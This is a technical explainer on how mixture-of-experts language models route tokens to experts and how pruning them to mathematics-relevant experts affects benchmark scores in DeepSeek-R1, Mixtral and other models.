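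Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested the router itself by shuffling or reversing the tokens in 16 sequences of web text, which changes each token's context but not how often it occurs. The highest probability that the routers gave to any expert fell. If routing depended only on the current token, the order would make no difference.

A single symbol can also take different routes. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the router's first-choice expert in each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something and colons in clock times took visibly different paths. An equals sign in an equation could well take a different path from one in a program.

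*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1,024 experts per layer, 86% of the experts used for the word "bank" differed between texts about rivers and texts about finance. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how much the experts differ between two texts about rivers. Olson and colleagues made that kind of comparison for DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral and found that the difference in meaning still affected which experts were used.

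Routing can even distinguish one mathematics problem from another. In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models attempt contest problems 64 times each and compared the routing just before the model wrote the marker that ends its answer. For ten problems and a Qwen3 model, answers with similar routing belonged to the same problem, with fewer than 5% exceptions. This comparison holds constant the token the model is about to write, but the token it has just read may differ from problem to problem. A general mathematics expert couldn't explain the differences in routing, since it would presumably serve all ten problems.

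### The same content in different languages

The opposite approach is to change the tokens and keep the content. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared English with 12 other languages in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b, using versions of the same passages from professional datasets. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all the tokens, then measured how far this average was from the English average using a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

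Translations and their English originals used quite different experts in the first and last layers, but much more similar ones in the middle layers. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, it appeared only for languages the model can partly process, such as French and Chinese. A Bengali translation shares almost no words with the English text, so token identity can't explain why the two use similar experts.

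Routing seems to depend on how well the model understands the text. The better a model did on a reading test in a language, the more its middle layers routed that language like English. The correlation between test score and divergence from English routing was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, and weaker in gpt-oss-20b, between −0.40 and −0.60. Routing for Bambara, which the models hardly understand, stayed far from English routing throughout.

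Bandarkar and colleagues also compared the general English passages with GSM8K. Mathematics differed most from general text in the middle layers, which is the reverse of the pattern for languages, though weaker. If digits and symbols alone caused the difference, we would expect it to be greatest in the early and late layers, where routing depends most on particular tokens. This is some of the better evidence that routing responds to more than notation. But GSM8K's word problems also differ from the general passages in style, and a middle layer could still treat all numbers alike.

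### Boosting mathematics experts in other languages

The same study changed the routing to test the effect on mathematics. Bandarkar and colleagues counted an expert as a mathematics expert if its share of GSM8K tokens exceeded its share of general English tokens by more than a threshold, typically 30 percentage points. The invented expert above would not qualify at that threshold, because its difference is only 8.3 points. An expert for all numbers, operators and units still might. At 30 points, no expert that qualified for mathematics or medicine also qualified for a language other than English.

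They then boosted the mathematics experts in the middle layers while the models solved MGSM, which has 250 translated grade-school problems per language. In Qwen3 and Phi-3.5-MoE, they raised each expert's logit by half the standard deviation of the logits in its layer. In gpt-oss-20b, they raised it above all the others, so the router had to pick that expert. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after.

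| Model | Layers changed | Experts boosted | Ten other languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 22 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 95.2 → 94.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 88.0 → 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 9 | 68.9 → 71.5 | 89.6 → 89.2 |

The largest gain was in Swahili, where gpt-oss-20b went from 52.4% to 62.0%. Scores fell in some languages, such as Thai, where Qwen3 lost 4.4 points. The English scores also fell slightly, so the change didn't make the models better at mathematics in general. It probably helped them use the same experts for mathematics in other languages that they already use in English.

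The gains are small, and Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the layers, the threshold and the strength of the boost for each model. Boosting experts in layers slightly outside the chosen range made the scores worse. They got a clearer sign that the models need a task's experts when they stopped the router from picking them. This lowered scores only slightly in the early and late layers, but caused a large drop in the middle layers.

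These experts are evidently useful for more than English vocabulary. But a translated word problem usually keeps its digits, so an expert for numbers would also be useful in every language. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these experts are for mathematics or for numerals.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, blocked experts that mostly serve one language. With no experts blocked, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved an average of 84.5% of MGSM problems across eight languages. Blocking each language's own experts lowered the average to 73.1% in early layers and 78.4% in late layers, but only to 83.6% in middle layers. In Swahili, the score fell from 54.8% to 6.8% with early layers blocked, 20.4% with late layers and 48.0% with middle layers. This fits the idea that the middle layers process a problem in much the same way in any language.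 However, these layers also contain fewer experts that mostly serve one language, so blocking them removes less of the model.

### Why similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think that researchers have been looking for the cause of specialization in the wrong place. Their argument starts from the fact that the router is only a matrix:

1. The difference between two tokens' logits is the difference between their hidden states multiplied by the router's matrix: x₁ · W_g − x₂ · W_g = (x₁ − x₂) · W_g.
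2. A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most some fixed factor s. The difference between the logits is therefore at most s times the difference between the hidden states.
3. If two hidden states are close, their logits must also be close, and the router will usually pick the same experts.

In the earlier example, the router picks two of four experts, whose logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1. If s is 2 and another token's hidden state is 0.1 away, none of that token's logits can differ from these by more than 0.2. The second and third logits are 1 apart, so the router must pick the same two experts for both tokens.

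In real models s can be misleadingly large, because it may apply to a direction in which hidden states hardly vary. Wang and colleagues therefore derive a tighter limit from how much the router lengthens differences in the main directions in which hidden states vary. They add a term for the other directions and find that it is usually small.

A test of the prediction on the middle layers of five models found that pairs of tokens with similar hidden states always had similar router logits, while pairs with different hidden states could have either similar or different logits. In a comparison of 100 ordinary web texts with 100 mathematical ones, texts with similar average hidden states used similar experts. A mathematical text and an ordinary one tended to have less similar hidden states than two texts of the same kind, which explains why they use different experts but not what makes their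 hidden states different. The average over a text full of equals signs will partly reflect the equals signs.

The argument also shows only that the logits are similar, not that the same experts are chosen. If the third logit in the example were 0.9 instead of 0, a small change could swap the second and third experts. Such changes are common in practice. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 tokens of mathematical web text and kept only the strongest 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in their hidden states. The router's first choice mostly stayed the same, but its sixth choice changed for more than 40% of the tokens.

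The paper's own results show that tokens with very different hidden states can get the same experts, which contradicts its claim that similar hidden states are necessary as well as sufficient for similar expert use. This happens because a router responds to only a few directions in the hidden state. A Mixtral router produces 8 logits from the hidden state's 4,096 numbers, so at most 8 independent directions can affect its choice.

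*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* uses this fact to split each hidden state into a part that affects the router and a part that can't. In six models, the second part held most of the information about the token's identity and language, especially in the middle layers. Some of this is unavoidable because the second part is far larger, so clustering provides better evidence. The paper also grouped tokens by each part across layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and looked at ten tokens from each group. These samples contained 4.3 different tokens on average when grouped by the part that affects routing, compared with 1.1 when grouped by the other part.

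### What load balancing does to a shared subject

Wang and colleagues also explain how load balancing could prevent a router from responding to mathematics. Suppose each hidden state in a group of tokens is the sum of a shared part, μ, and an individual part that averages to zero over the group. If μ raises one expert's logit more than the others', the router tends to favour that expert for the whole group. If two experts have equal logits, raising one logit by 1 increases that expert's routing weight from 50% to 73%.

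The balancing penalty discourages this. It is lowest when μ raises every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so μ has no effect on the routing. In a group made up entirely of mathematics, μ includes whatever mathematical tokens have in common. The penalty therefore trains the router not to respond to the shared features that would define a mathematics expert. In a mixed group, being mathematical is one of the differences between tokens, so the router can use it.

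Wang and colleagues suggest this may be why Qiu and colleagues saw little specialization when they balanced over small groups. If so, balancing over small groups should harm experts for symbols less than experts for subjects, because an equals sign still differs from the other tokens in a mathematical text. Some models could then have experts for mathematical notation without having experts for mathematics.

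The proof assumes that the logits are small and that training only balances the load, but there is some evidence from real models. In gpt-oss-20b, which uses a balancing penalty, the hidden states within a text become more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's outputs don't, because the router responds less to what the hidden states share. Wang and colleagues didn't see this in Trinity Mini or Moonlight, which have no such penalty. But the developers of those models also used a different optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters during training. And in Trinity Mini the hidden states didn't become more alike, so the router had less to suppress.

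### If the hidden states do the sorting

Wang and colleagues conclude that specialization comes from how a model organizes its hidden states, not from the router. On this account, the router only divides the possible hidden states into regions, and a mathematics expert is one whose region happens to contain a lot of mathematics.

Routing depends on the router's matrix as well as the hidden states. Training adjusts this matrix, which determines which directions in those states affect the choice of expert. Two models with the same hidden states could therefore have different routers, only one of which responds to the difference between mathematics and prose. Balancing expert load over small groups of tokens could produce this result.

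Which component sorts the tokens matters little to someone who wants to remove experts, because an expert that receives equations learns from them whatever the reason. But if routing depends so closely on hidden states, deleting experts in one layer will change which experts the routers in later layers choose, so counts of expert use in the full model are only a rough guide to which experts the smaller model will need.

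### Separating the subject from the notation

To tell whether the router responds to mathematics or to its symbols, one would need to vary the subject and the notation separately. The table uses invented numbers to show what share of the tokens in four kinds of text the router would send to an expert that responds to symbols and to one that responds to mathematics.

| Text | Example | Symbol expert | Mathematics expert |
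|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in notation | "3x + 5 = 20" | 30% | 30% |
| Mathematics in words | "Three times a number, plus five, is twenty" | 11% | 30% |
| Notation without mathematics | "width = 20" in a settings file | 30% | 11% |
| Ordinary prose | "She is late three times a week" | 11% | 11% |

Studies that compare mathematical text with prose mostly compare the first and last rows of the table, and the two experts look identical in those rows. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes an expert in OLMoE that closes LaTeX brackets. That expert would probably resemble the symbol expert if it were tested on LaTeX from other subjects.

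Equations and sentences use different tokens, so the best comparisons are between rows that have tokens in common. The equation and the settings file share equals signs, while the word problem and ordinary prose share words such as "three", "times" and "is". If an expert receives more of these shared tokens from the mathematical text in both comparisons, neither symbols nor vocabulary can explain the difference.

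No study seems to have compared all four kinds of text, but some have varied the form of mathematical text. Zhou and colleagues compared questions that ask for a written answer with multiple-choice questions. Samples of questions in the same subject area or language shared 35% of their top neurons when their formats differed and 61–67% when their formats matched. Any two of the nine groups shared about 17% on average. The top neurons therefore depend heavily on a question's format, but also on its content.

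Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 contest problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. They compared the sets of experts that handled 80% of the tokens in each solution. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as solutions to two different problems by one model. When one model solved the same problem repeatedly, its solutions shared considerably more. The way a model writes therefore affects the routing about as much as the problem it is solving. The shared 60% could include experts for mathematics in general, but we can't tell without comparing solutions to non-mathematical problems.

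In the experiment closest to a comparison of words with notation, Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, had to explain the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language. Other pairs of prompts covered different concepts in the same style, or contest problems with instructions to solve them in different languages. While the model processed the questions, expert use was nearly identical within each pair. Once it began to answer, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and the questions gave no indication of which would happen. Even a sharp fall would be hard to interpret, because a plain explanation often contains less mathematics as well as fewer symbols.

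A full comparison would also have to include the solutions that models write. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used the same experts until the model began its answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that these layers are already preparing the opening of the reply, which is similar for every prompt. A study that recorded routing only for the questions could miss mathematics experts that the model uses when working out the answer.

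## Removing or keeping the mathematics experts of DeepSeek-R1

Researchers have to delete experts from a model and test what remains to find out whether the model needs its mathematics experts or can work with only those. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, tested both possibilities with DeepSeek-R1, which runs 8 of the 256 routed experts in each layer.

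The aim of removing experts was to save memory. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 750 GB of memory even at one byte per parameter, so running it takes two machines with eight large GPUs each. It fits on one machine if half of its routed experts are deleted.

### How far mathematics shares its experts

Dong and colleagues ran three sets of problems through the model. The mathematics problems came from AIME 2023, an earlier year of the competition that many researchers use as a test. The science problems were graduate-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, and the programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. They ranked the experts in each layer by gating score and compared the rankings.

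The top two experts for each subject were entirely different. Longer lists had more in common.

| Lists compared | Experts in each list | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subjects | 16 | 33–40% | 6% |
| Two subjects | 128 | 70–74% | 50% |
| Two mathematics contests | 128 | 84–89% | 50% |

Only five or six of the top 16 experts for mathematics are also in the top 16 for code or for science, but that is more than the one expected by chance. When the lists are extended to 128 experts, those for two subjects share 90 to 95. Two random lists of that length would be expected to share 64, because 128 is half the layer. The overlap is highest in the early layers.

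The four contests were AIME 2023, 2024 and 2025 and the February 2025 round of HMMT, another competition. If we correct for chance as Olson and colleagues did for word meanings, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement is 0.40–0.48 between two subjects and 0.68–0.78 between two contests. The model clearly uses a more consistent set of experts within contest mathematics than across subjects, though the experts for different subjects also overlap considerably.

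Finding these experts takes very little text. Five programming problems were enough to identify over 90% of the top 128, and 25 identified 99%.

### Deleting the experts that only one subject ranks highly

For the removal test, Dong and colleagues deleted the experts in the top 128 for mathematics but not for science or code. They did the same for the other two subjects and gave each reduced model all three exams. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

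| Experts deleted | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.00 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Mathematics only | 67.33 | 69.19 | 65.27 |
| Code only | 78.67 | 71.72 | 55.68 |
| Science only | 79.33 | 59.09 | 61.07 |

Each deletion lowered the score in its own subject by 8 to 12 points and changed the other scores by about 2 points at most. This pattern would be expected if the model needs certain experts mainly for mathematics. A general loss of quality would have lowered all three scores.

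However, the model kept most of its mathematical ability. It solved about 20 of the 30 AIME problems, down from about 23, which is 86% of its original score. One reason may be that the experts the router substitutes for the deleted ones are nearly as good. Another may be that the deletion left in place every expert that mathematics shares with code or science, and these make up most of the experts the model uses heavily for mathematics.

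Dong and colleagues don't report how many experts they deleted, but the overlaps between the lists limit the number. The mathematics list shares at least 90 of its 128 experts with each of the other lists, so at most about 38 experts per layer can be on the mathematics list alone, and the number could be as low as about 5. If being on the science list were independent of being on the code list, it would be about 128 × 0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 10. So the deletion removed between 2% and 15% of the experts in a layer.

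The experiment also had no control that deleted the same number of random experts. The rows for code and science are a partial substitute, because deleting those experts didn't lower the AIME score. But those experts were by definition outside the mathematics top 128, so the model was using them less for mathematics. A stricter control would delete experts that the model uses just as heavily for mathematics but also uses for other subjects. If that lowered the AIME score by 10 points or more, the experts found only on the mathematics list would matter no more to mathematics than the shared ones do.

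### Whether a thirty-problem contest can settle it

Each problem in AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 percentage points in a single attempt. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on this contest can vary by up to 15 points between runs of the same model with different random seeds. A 10-point fall in one attempt would therefore be weak evidence that the model had become worse at mathematics.

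The removal results are averages over five attempts. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found that averages over eight attempts had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for a model that solves about 28% of AIME 2024. Because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, it would be about 2.5 points for an average over five attempts, and about 3.6 points for the difference between two such averages. If DeepSeek-R1's scores vary similarly, the fall of 10.67 points is about three standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

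Dong and colleagues later gave the complete model 32 attempts at each problem, and its average was slightly lower, at 77.08% instead of 78.00%. They then report the fall as 77.08% to 67.33%. But 67.33% is 101 correct answers out of 150, and no whole number of correct answers out of 960 rounds to it, so the lower score evidently still comes from five attempts at each problem.

More attempts at the same 30 problems also wouldn't show how the model does on different problems. If the three lost problems were all geometry, the deleted experts might be for geometry. The AIME 2025 and HMMT problems would have been a useful check, but Dong and colleagues report no removal results for them.

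### Scoring an expert by what it changes

To choose which experts to keep, Dong and colleagues developed a scoring method called EASY-EP. Trying out every possible set would be hopeless, since there are more than 10⁷⁵ ways to keep 128 of 256 experts in a single layer. EASY-EP needs only one pass over a small sample of text:

1. Take 25 problems from the domain. For mathematics, these come from AIME 2023, so none of them is in the contests used for testing.
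2. Let the complete model write its solutions, and join each problem to its solution.
3. Run this text through the model and give each expert a score.
4. Keep the 128 or 64 experts with the highest scores in each layer and delete the rest, without any further training.

The shared experts stay, as they aren't part of the scoring. An expert's score is

I(Eᵢ) = Σₜ gᵢ,ₜ · ‖eᵢ,ₜ‖ · sₜ

Here gᵢ,ₜ is the expert's gate value for token t, and ‖eᵢ,ₜ‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. Their product is the size of the expert's contribution to the hidden state. *The Expert Strikes Back* used the same measure to rank passages.

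The last factor, sₜ, weights the token. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the token's hidden states before and after the routed experts add their outputs. For some tokens in some layers, the similarity is over 99%, so the choice of experts hardly matters there. Other tokens change a great deal, and EASY-EP gives more weight to the experts that handle them.

Suppose one expert runs on 100 tokens with a gate value of 0.2, an output of length 0.5 and a token weight of 0.01. EASY-EP gives it a score of 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1. Another expert runs on 10 tokens with the same gate value, but its output has length 2 and the token weight is 0.2, so its score is 10 × 0.2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. EASY-EP would keep the second expert over the first, even though the first runs ten times as often.

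Dong and colleagues repeated the removal test with this score in place of the gating score. Deleting the mathematics-only experts lowered AIME 2024 by about 5 points, to 72.67, and deleting the code-only experts lowered LiveCodeBench by just 1 point, to 62.27. Only the science score fell by as much as before, with GPQA dropping to 58.23. They suspect that the effects shrank because the lists overlap more under EASY-EP, at 74–77%, which leaves fewer experts to delete. But a fall of 5 points on AIME could well be chance, so the evidence that DeepSeek-R1 needs mathematics-only experts comes mainly from the first version of the test.

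### Mathematics with half the experts, or a quarter

Keeping experts has much more dramatic results. The table compares EASY-EP with three simpler ways to choose them: by gating score, by frequency (how often the router picks an expert) and at random.

| Experts kept per layer | Chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | (all) | 78.00 | 65.33 | 45.33 |
| 128 | EASY-EP | 80.67 | 66.67 | 48.33 |
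| 128 | Gating score | 69.33 | 58.67 | 37.33 |
| 128 | Frequency | 19.33 | 13.33 | 7.33 |
| 128 | Random | 8.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 64 | EASY-EP | 72.67 | 55.33 | 36.00 |
| 64 | Gating score | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 64 | Frequency | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 64 | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Averaged over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scores 77.08 as a complete model, 79.17 with 128 experts and 72.81 with 64. So half the routed experts are enough for contest mathematics, and a quarter are almost enough.

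Memorized answers can't explain this. The smaller model did at least as well as the complete one on HMMT, which took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released the model. AIME 2024 is a suspect test because its problems are partly in models' training data, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) notes that some models can complete half of them from memory.

The pruned model's gain is too small to need an explanation. It scored 2.1 points higher on AIME 2024, and on the estimate above, the difference between two 32-attempt averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model did slightly better because losing irrelevant experts makes it rely more on those for mathematics.

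Dong and colleagues also pruned DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model that isn't built for long reasoning. Keeping a quarter of its experts instead of half lowered its AIME 2024 score only slightly, from 55.21% to 53.12%, but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 46.71 to 27.99. They also tried ranking the experts of all layers together, so that some layers kept more than others. This made no real difference to DeepSeek-R1's mathematics with half the experts, but with a quarter it lowered the AIME score from 72.67 to 65.33.

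For prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, the same hardware produced 2.99 times as much text with 128 experts as with the full model, and 4.33 times as much with 64. With prompts and answers of 4,000 tokens, the figures fell to 2.51 and 2.97. Part of the gain comes from fitting the smaller model on one machine instead of two, so the second machine can run another copy.

### Why the most-used experts were not enough

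With only the 128 experts that the router picked most often for mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 solved 19.33% of AIME 2024. That is better than with a random half, but far below the 69.33% it solved with the experts that had the highest gating scores, or the 80.67% with those chosen by EASY-EP. On LiveCodeBench, the most-used half scored 16.17, below the random half's 20.96.

According to Dong and colleagues, the lists of experts selected by frequency and by gating score are about 90% the same, differing by only about 13 experts per layer. Oddly, exchanging those 13 or so experts in each layer changed the AIME score by 50 points.

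One possible explanation is that a few experts are vital for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies ten such experts in DeepSeek-R1, five routed and five shared. Without them, the model repeated itself and could no longer reason. If counting drops even one or two of the routed ones, the damage could be severe. A score that includes the size of an expert's output would probably keep them. A random half of the routed experts would include all five only about once in 32 draws.

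Another result from Dong and colleagues fits this explanation. With 64 experts, selecting by gating score alone gave 2.67% on AIME 2024. Multiplying each gate value by the length of the expert's output raised this to 65.33%, and multiplying it by the token weight instead raised it to 70.00%. Either factor would help keep an expert that makes very large changes to a few tokens. Still, nobody seems to have checked whether the frequency list omits the super experts.

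The low scores also don't necessarily mean that the pruned models have lost mathematical knowledge. Dong and colleagues saw heavily pruned models write nonsense and fail to give an option letter on GPQA, where a model that kept only the 64 most-used experts scored 17.68%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Long solutions are especially vulnerable to such failures. If a model has a 5% chance of starting to write nonsense in every 1,000 tokens, it will complete 90% of 2,000-token answers without doing so, but only 46% of 15,000-token answers.

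This is a fairly serious problem for studies that only count routing, because their lists of the most active experts may accurately describe where the tokens go but still leave out experts that the model needs. The 19.33% isn't a direct test of routing preference, though, because frequency also favors experts that are just as busy with everything else. Dong and colleagues didn't try keeping the experts with the highest preference.

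### What else the mathematics half can do

Random halves can lose experts that every subject needs, so halves that the same method chose for other subjects make a better comparison.

| 128 experts chosen for | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.67 | 46.11 | 46.91 |
| Code | 38.00 | 61.11 | 39.90 |
| Science | 64.64 | 53.59 | 70.12 |
| Several domains at once | 80.67 | 58.38 | 70.51 |
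| Nothing (random) | 8.33 | 20.96 | 41.41 |

Experts chosen for science solved 64.64% of the mathematics problems. Keeping the half of the experts chosen for mathematics, rather than a random half, adds 72 points on AIME 2024. Keeping the half chosen for science adds 56, even though its calibration set included no mathematics contests. Most of the advantage over random selection is therefore not specific to mathematics. The remaining 16 points are probably too many to be due to chance, and they measure the effect of choosing experts for mathematics better than the full 72 do.

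The code half did much worse, at 38.00%. Yet under EASY-EP the code and science lists each share 77% of their experts with the mathematics list, so each half includes about 99 of the 128 mathematics experts and omits about 29. The 29 that the code half omits evidently matter far more for AIME than the 29 that the science half omits. Science questions often involve calculation, which may be why their list includes the experts most important for contest problems.

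Experts selected for mathematics work less well on science questions than experts selected for science work on mathematics. The half of the experts selected for mathematics scored 46.91 on GPQA, only 5 points above a random half. A physics question may need algebra, so selecting for science can keep experts used for mathematics. Algebra problems need no chemistry, so selecting for mathematics removes the experts used for it.

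Other abilities declined even more. With only the half of its experts chosen for mathematics, the model scored 46.43 on a medical licensing exam, down from 92.66. On AgentBench-OS, where the model has to carry out tasks on a computer's operating system, its score fell from 40.51 to 3.47, below the 7.64 it scored with a random half. These drops show that the complete model used the deleted experts.

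The mathematics half is specialized in that sense, but a half chosen for several domains at once matched it on AIME 2024. Dong and colleagues chose this second half by rescaling each domain's scores to sum to one in every layer, then averaging them across domains. Its 128 experts nearly matched the complete model in code and science, and scored 34.72 on AgentBench-OS, most of the complete model's score. They did worse than the mathematics half on the newer contests, scoring 62.00 against 66.67 on AIME 2025 and 39.33 against 48.33 on HMMT.

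So DeepSeek-R1 can do most of the mathematics, code, science and computer tasks in these tests with the same half of its experts. Dong and colleagues attribute this to experts for general reasoning that the domains share. These resemble the standing committee described by Wang, Xu and colleagues, though on a much larger scale. When 128 experts are kept, choosing them for mathematics alone improves results slightly on hard mathematics problems but makes them much worse in other domains.

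### Contest solutions or mathematics

The choice of calibration text mattered almost as much as the scoring method. Dong and colleagues scored the experts on different kinds of text and kept 128 each time. The text for each column of the table comes from that column's subject.

| Calibration text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with the model's own solutions | 80.67 | 61.11 | 70.12 |
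| The model's own solutions alone | 77.33 | 59.28 | 70.10 |
| Problems with reference answers | 75.33 | 53.89 | 67.98 |
| Problems alone | 66.00 | 50.90 | 70.81 |
| Pretraining text from the same domain | 29.33 | 38.32 | 66.16 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved only 29.33% of AIME 2024 when it kept the experts that scored highest on mathematical pretraining text. It solved more than twice as many problems with experts chosen from its solutions to science questions, and 38.00% with experts chosen from its solutions to programming problems. The model's reasoning about other subjects was apparently a better guide to the experts it needs for a mathematics contest than mathematical text was. If the model had a fixed set of experts for mathematics, any good sample of mathematical text should have been enough to find them, so these results suggest that it does not.

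Pruning based on general web text did worst of all and left the model unable to solve any AIME problem. Such pruning doesn't harm every mixture-of-experts model this badly. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026), a Qwen3 model kept most of its coding ability after pruning based on web text, while OLMoE lost nearly all of its coding ability.

The model's own solutions may also matter for reasons that have little to do with experts. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports the same order in dense models, which have no experts. Web text does badly, problems alone help but aren't enough, and the model's own reasoning works best. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) reports that a model's own reasoning also works better for this purpose than reasoning by a stronger model. A model that writes thousands of tokens before it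 answers needs the parts that sustain its reasoning, and those parts can be identified only from samples of that reasoning.

"Mathematics" in this study therefore means only short competition problems, solved in DeepSeek-R1's own long-winded style. The 84–89% overlap shows that the experts carry over between competitions, but the four competitions are very similar. Dong and colleagues didn't test the mathematics half on formal proofs, university analysis or a page of a textbook. The poor result with pretraining text suggests that the experts most active on a textbook page could be a rather different half of the model.

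## Pruning other models down to their mathematics experts

DeepSeek-R1 did as well on mathematics contests with half of its 256 routed experts per layer as with all of them. Two models with 128 experts per layer also lose little mathematical ability when researchers delete half the experts, but Mixtral, with 8 per layer, and gpt-oss-20b, with 32, lose a lot. Having more experts to choose from probably helps, but the researchers also used different methods to choose which experts to delete.

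### Mixtral with six or four experts

Mixtral seems an unlikely model to contain a separate mathematics part, since its router sends ArXiv papers and philosophy to much the same experts. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Experts are Equal*, pruned it anyway. With only 8 experts per layer, they could try every possible set instead of scoring experts one by one:

1. They ran 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens through the complete model and saved the inputs and outputs of each mixture-of-experts layer.
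2. In each layer, they tried every set of 6 experts (there are 28) or of 4 (there are 70) on the saved inputs.
3. They kept the set whose output was closest to the original output and deleted the other experts.

They did this once with C4, a large collection of web text, and once with text from the training set of MATH. Then they tested the pruned models on GSM8K without further training. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

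| Experts kept per layer | Chosen with | Mixtral | Mixtral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (all) | 58.61 | 63.46 |
| 6 | MATH | 51.25 | 58.38 |
| 6 | C4 | 41.02 | 48.52 |
| 6 | Nothing (random) | 36.39 | 39.80 |
| 4 | MATH | 37.07 | 47.01 |
| 4 | C4 | 24.87 | 30.40 |
| 4 | Nothing (random) | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Choosing experts with mathematical text instead of web text added 10 to 17 points. The benefit carries over from MATH's competition problems to GSM8K's much easier ones. When Lu and colleagues kept six experts per layer, the two texts led to the same six in only 4 of the 32 layers. Two random choices would agree in about one. So Mixtral's experts differ in how much they matter for mathematics.

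Lu and colleagues also tried Wanda, which removes half of the individual weights instead of whole experts. Mixtral solved 14.10% of GSM8K after pruning with C4 and 20.39% after pruning with MATH. Mathematical text evidently helps to preserve mathematical ability even when the method ignores the boundaries between experts, so some of the benefit has nothing to do with experts.

Writing out a solution is much easier to disrupt than ranking given answers. On eight tests that only require ranking, the same kind of random half averaged 56.41, compared with 67.58 for the complete model. So it would also be wrong to conclude from the 0.68% that a random half happens to omit the mathematics experts.

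Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, found the same pattern without deleting any experts, by running fewer of them per token. Running about two thirds of the usual number preserved 98.8% of performance on average across nine models. But with only 2 experts running instead of 8, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 60.4% of its score on knowledge questions and only 13.5% on mathematics and code. Running fewer experts doesn't single out any mathematics experts, so a steep fall in mathematics after pruning is weak evidence that the deleted experts specialized in it.

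### What expert pruning leaves in place

Each of Mixtral's experts consists of three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers. The experts therefore have

32 layers × 8 experts × 3 matrices × 4,096 × 14,336 ≈ 45.1 billion parameters

out of a total of about 47 billion. The rest, less than 2 billion, is mostly in the attention layers and the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into hidden states and back. If we keep half the experts, we keep 22.5 billion of their parameters and all of the rest, which makes about 24 billion. At two bytes per parameter, that takes about 48 GB. The complete model needs two GPUs with 80 GB each, whereas the pruned one fits on a single GPU.

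Expert pruning leaves the attention layers and any shared experts intact. A model pruned to its mathematics experts still has its French vocabulary and the attention layers it used for other tasks, such as reading contracts.

So even an ideal choice of experts might produce a smaller model that is good at mathematics but can still do other tasks. Such a model is enough for anyone who just wants to save memory.

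### Scoring experts by their average contribution

Trying every set is out of the question in models with many small experts. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, instead give each expert a score:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens x on which expert j runs

The REAP method again measures an expert's contribution by the product of the gate value gⱼ(x) and the output length ‖fⱼ(x)‖. It deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer.

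EASY-EP, the method Dong and colleagues used on DeepSeek-R1, adds up an expert's contributions, giving some tokens extra weight, while REAP averages them. Suppose one expert runs on 1,000 tokens and contributes 0.1 each time, and another runs on 20 tokens and contributes 0.4 each time. A simple sum ranks the first expert higher, 100 to 8, while REAP's average ranks the second higher. Lasby and colleagues chose the average to protect specialized experts that run rarely but contribute a lot when they do.

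As a result, the experts that REAP keeps for mathematics aren't necessarily the ones the model uses most for mathematics.

### Deleting experts or merging them

Another way to shrink a model is to merge similar experts by averaging their weights. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging does more damage than deleting experts, even though it keeps something of each one, because the router can no longer mix the merged experts differently for different tokens.

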